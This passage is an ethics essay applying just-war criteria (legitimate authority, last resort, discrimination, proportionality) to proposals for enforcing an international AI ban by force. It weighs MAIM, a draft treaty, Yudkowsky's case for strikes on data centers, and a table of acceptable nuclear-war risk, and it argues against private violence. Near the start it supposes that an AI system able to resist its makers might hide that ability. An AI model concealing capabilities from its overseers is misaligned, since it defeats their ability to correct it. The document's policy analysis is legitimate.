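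A defender can reply that the last chance to act may come long before the harm, as with the asteroid that engineers could deflect only this month. This argument is serious in the case of AI, because a system able to resist its makers might hide that ability until it was too late to stop it. But somebody has to judge when the last chance has come. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and neither country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The world may have been lucky, but an attack would certainly have meant war, while the war it was meant to prevent was only possible.

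Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thinks that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The UN Security Council condemned the strike at the time. The comparison is also imperfect, because Israel feared that Iraq would use a bomb on purpose, whereas a government building AI to cure a local disease would threaten its neighbours only by accident. Those neighbours would have more reason to try persuasion first.

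### Who may order an attack

Under MAIM, each state judges for itself whether a rival's AI project is too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. A government that put the risk of extinction at 20% could then attack a project that most others considered harmless. A government that merely wanted to stay ahead could justify an attack by claiming to be worried about extinction.

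The draft treaty improves on this, but it oddly requires prior agreement for inspections and not for attacks. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, must agree unanimously before inspectors can enter a suspected site. A member may attack the site without a vote, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. If the attack turned out to be unjustified, the Council could impose sanctions, but these would not undo any deaths. It would make more sense to require the Council's agreement for an attack too, at least when there was time to seek it.

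Only countries that sign the treaty accept its enforcement in advance, and they remain subject to attack if they withdraw. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* that most agreements bind only their signatories, and that striking a country that never signed would be extraordinary. He thinks the danger justifies such a strike, because one country could otherwise doom all the rest.

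If everyone could see that extinction was nearly certain, the lack of consent would matter little, just as nobody needs a householder's permission to stop him burning down the street. But estimates of AI risk range from well below 1% to more than 99%, and a government does not gain authority over people who disagree because its own estimate is high. The wider the disagreement, the more important it is that a body representing both sides makes the decision.

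### Last resort

Except in emergencies, the draft treaty requires countries to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A coalition could also refuse to sell chips, which would be unusually effective because so few companies can make them.

Governments could turn the exception for emergencies into the normal case by assuming that AI always moves too fast for diplomacy. But the treaty gives a country accused of a violation five days to explain itself, and requires it to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's demand. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, so there should often be time for both the explanation and the inspection.

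*The Manhattan Trap* argues that military enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because no state whose leaders understood the danger of superintelligence would want to build it if they had even limited trust that others weren't building it either. Scher and colleagues want force available against a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would be beneficial. Force would probably be needed most in that case, but the target would sincerely dispute the danger. Better evidence might change its mind, and the attackers should make sure that they are not the mistaken ones.

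Anyone considering force has to compare it with the alternatives, even when extinction is highly likely. If sanctions would stop a project just as surely as bombs, bombing it is wrong even when the project would certainly kill everyone. The probability of extinction affects how much a small difference in effectiveness matters. Suppose an airstrike is one percentage point more likely than sanctions to stop a project. That point saves an expected 79 million lives if the project has a 99% chance of killing everyone, and 80,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

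### Staff and civilian services

The engineers, guards and cleaners at a data center are civilians, and the principle of discrimination forbids targeting them. An attack on the machines can still satisfy this principle if it would have succeeded even with the building empty. The attackers could show that they didn't intend to harm people by giving a warning, since an hour is enough time to leave a building but not to move thousands of chips.

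The draft treaty's protection for civilians is weaker than it should be. It tells members to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Walzer would ask attackers to accept some risk or give up some advantage to protect civilians, whereas this wording lets the mission come first. The draft lists only hardware and facilities as targets, but it doesn't explicitly forbid attacks on people.

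A government determined to end AI development for good might be tempted to kill researchers, because they could replace any machines it destroyed. The principle of discrimination forbids this whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 99%. Even someone who accepted an exception for supreme emergencies would have to show that the killing would work, and it probably wouldn't, because so many other people have similar skills. Scher and colleagues mention the lawful alternative of making the deliberate development of superintelligence an international crime and prosecuting offenders.

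Data centers also run services that civilians rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large ones far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. The distance would protect city residents from an explosion, but a remote data center may still run software for a hospital. If people die because an attack cuts off that software, their deaths count in the proportionality comparison, even if they occur hundreds of miles away.

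Threatening a data center is nevertheless much easier to defend than threatening a city. Nuclear deterrence usually relied on threatening retaliation that would have been wrong to carry out and pointless once deterrence had failed. A strike that disabled a dangerous AI project might be permissible, and it would still achieve its purpose after the threat had failed to deter. The argument from wrongful intentions therefore doesn't apply to this part of MAIM. It would apply if states also threatened to harm civilians, and Hendrycks and colleagues include threats against assets unrelated to AI among the most extreme steps states might take.

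### The risk of nuclear war

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* argues that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, the attack would start a war, "full stop". A full nuclear exchange between them could kill billions directly and starve billions more.

Whether a strike is proportionate depends on the chance that the project would kill everyone, the share of that danger the strike would remove, and the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. How much danger it would remove depends mostly on what other countries are doing. If a worldwide ban is working and one country breaks it, a strike might remove 90% of the danger. If everyone else is still developing AI, it might remove only 1%, because another project would soon take the first one's place.

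The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war at which a strike would save more lives than it took, assuming the war would kill 5 billion people and extinction would kill 8 billion.

| Chance that the project kills everyone | Strike to protect a working ban | Strike while others keep building |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Any risk | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.0016% |

If extinction is nearly certain and the ban is working, the strike saves 7.1 billion lives in expectation, more than a nuclear war would kill. Under McMahan's stricter standard for harm to innocent people, a strike certain to cause nuclear war would still be disproportionate, because 7.1 billion is not substantially more than the 5 billion killed. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the strike is proportionate only if nuclear war is fairly unlikely. If Vice's writer is right that an attack on China or the United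 States would start a war, and one such war in five went nuclear, the risk of nuclear war would be 20% and the strike would be disproportionate. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, a strike on any nuclear power would be very hard to justify.

Counting future generations would raise these limits, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even then, a government that expected a strike to remove 90% of the danger, but removed only 1%, would have accepted 90 times as much risk of war as the limit allowed.

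Strikes on countries without nuclear weapons easily pass the proportionality test. At a 0.1% risk, destroying one data center to protect a working ban would save 7.2 million lives in expectation and might kill only a few dozen people. Proportionality alone would therefore permit attacks on these countries on evidence that would never justify attacking a nuclear power, so their protection has to come from the requirements of legitimate authority and last resort.

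In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky considers what to do if North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips. He would have diplomats warn that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data center with conventional weapons. He doesn't expect North Korea to respond with a nuclear attack, because it would know the consequences, but he would not let fear of such an attack prevent the strike. Given his view that superintelligence would kill everyone, the table supports his position. Someone who put the risk at 10% would have to estimate how likely North Korea was to retaliate before agreeing with him.

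### Whether a threat of force makes war more likely

Critics think threats of force could cause a war without stopping AI. If China threatened to bomb American AI laboratories unless the United States dismantled them within six months, the American government would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite more demands. It might also hide its data centers and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

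Defenders answer that a ban backed by most of the great powers would be different from one country's ultimatum, and that vagueness is more dangerous than a clear threat. Yudkowsky cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree in advance on what each kind of hostile act means, so that nobody mistakes a limited one for the start of a wider war.

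Clarity alone can't make deterrence stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side must also be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become much harder to sabotage covertly. States could then deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. They might also be tempted to attack before a rival completed its defences.

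Yudkowsky also replies more broadly that all law depends on force. People who break a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. He said this openly because he thought people should know what his proposal could lead to. He doesn't think it makes much moral difference if the threat works without being carried out, so he can't defend it merely by saying that it will probably succeed.

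Accepting a risk of war is different from seeking one. A police officer who chases an armed robber accepts the risk of a gunfight without wanting it. But this is a difference in intention, and the chase can still be disproportionate if it endangers too many bystanders.

The comparison with ordinary law is weaker than it looks because the strike could lead to the deaths of people who had broken no law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says that good laws make force predictable and avoidable, so that people who pay their taxes know nobody will shoot them. An AI company could avoid an airstrike by obeying the ban, but obeying the law would not protect the residents of a city destroyed in the nuclear retaliation, who had no say in either government's decision. Their deaths might still be proportionate if the alternative was extinction, but calling the strike law enforcement does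 not show that they would be.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to private violence

In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky responded that April in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that he wanted Altman to fear no violence beyond the ordinary force of law, and that leaders of the movement against superintelligence were begging their supporters not to be violent.

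He mainly argues that private violence could not prevent extinction. If the head of one AI company stopped work, its owners would replace him. If the company closed, its researchers would join other companies, which would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. Only a worldwide ban could work, and no private person can impose one.

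This argument holds however likely extinction is. Yudkowsky compares a desperate attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. It makes no difference whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis, since killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike over AI, and UnHerd's reviewer of the book remarked that they were, if anything, underreacting given their beliefs. The reviewer was leading up to the case for a treaty, not for violence. But a greater danger doesn't always call for a more extreme act, because the act may not reduce the danger.

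The same argument limits what states may do. Bombing one data center while every other country keeps building would also achieve very little, which is why the acceptable risk of war in the right-hand column of the table is so low. Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes depends on a ban that is already working nearly everywhere else, and no such ban exists.

He also says that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, and that attacks reduce public sympathy for a movement. Some readers of the essay doubted the statistics, because groups that win through violence have reason to hide the violence afterwards. Even if violence sometimes helped other movements, that would not make AI researchers any harder to replace.

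The case against private violence should not rest on effectiveness alone, since an attacker may convince himself that his attack will be the one that works. Private violence also fails the other just-war criteria. AI researchers and executives are civilians, and their families and neighbours are even more obviously so. A lone attacker is accountable to nobody, and no one can check his evidence or call him off if he is wrong.

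One reader objected that whether force is lawful doesn't always depend on whether a state uses it. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that the king was breaking. But Parliament could at least claim to represent the country, and it was resisting a king who had ruled for years without it. A person who attacks an AI executive represents nobody and has peaceful options. Yudkowsky describes using one when the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added restrictions on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.
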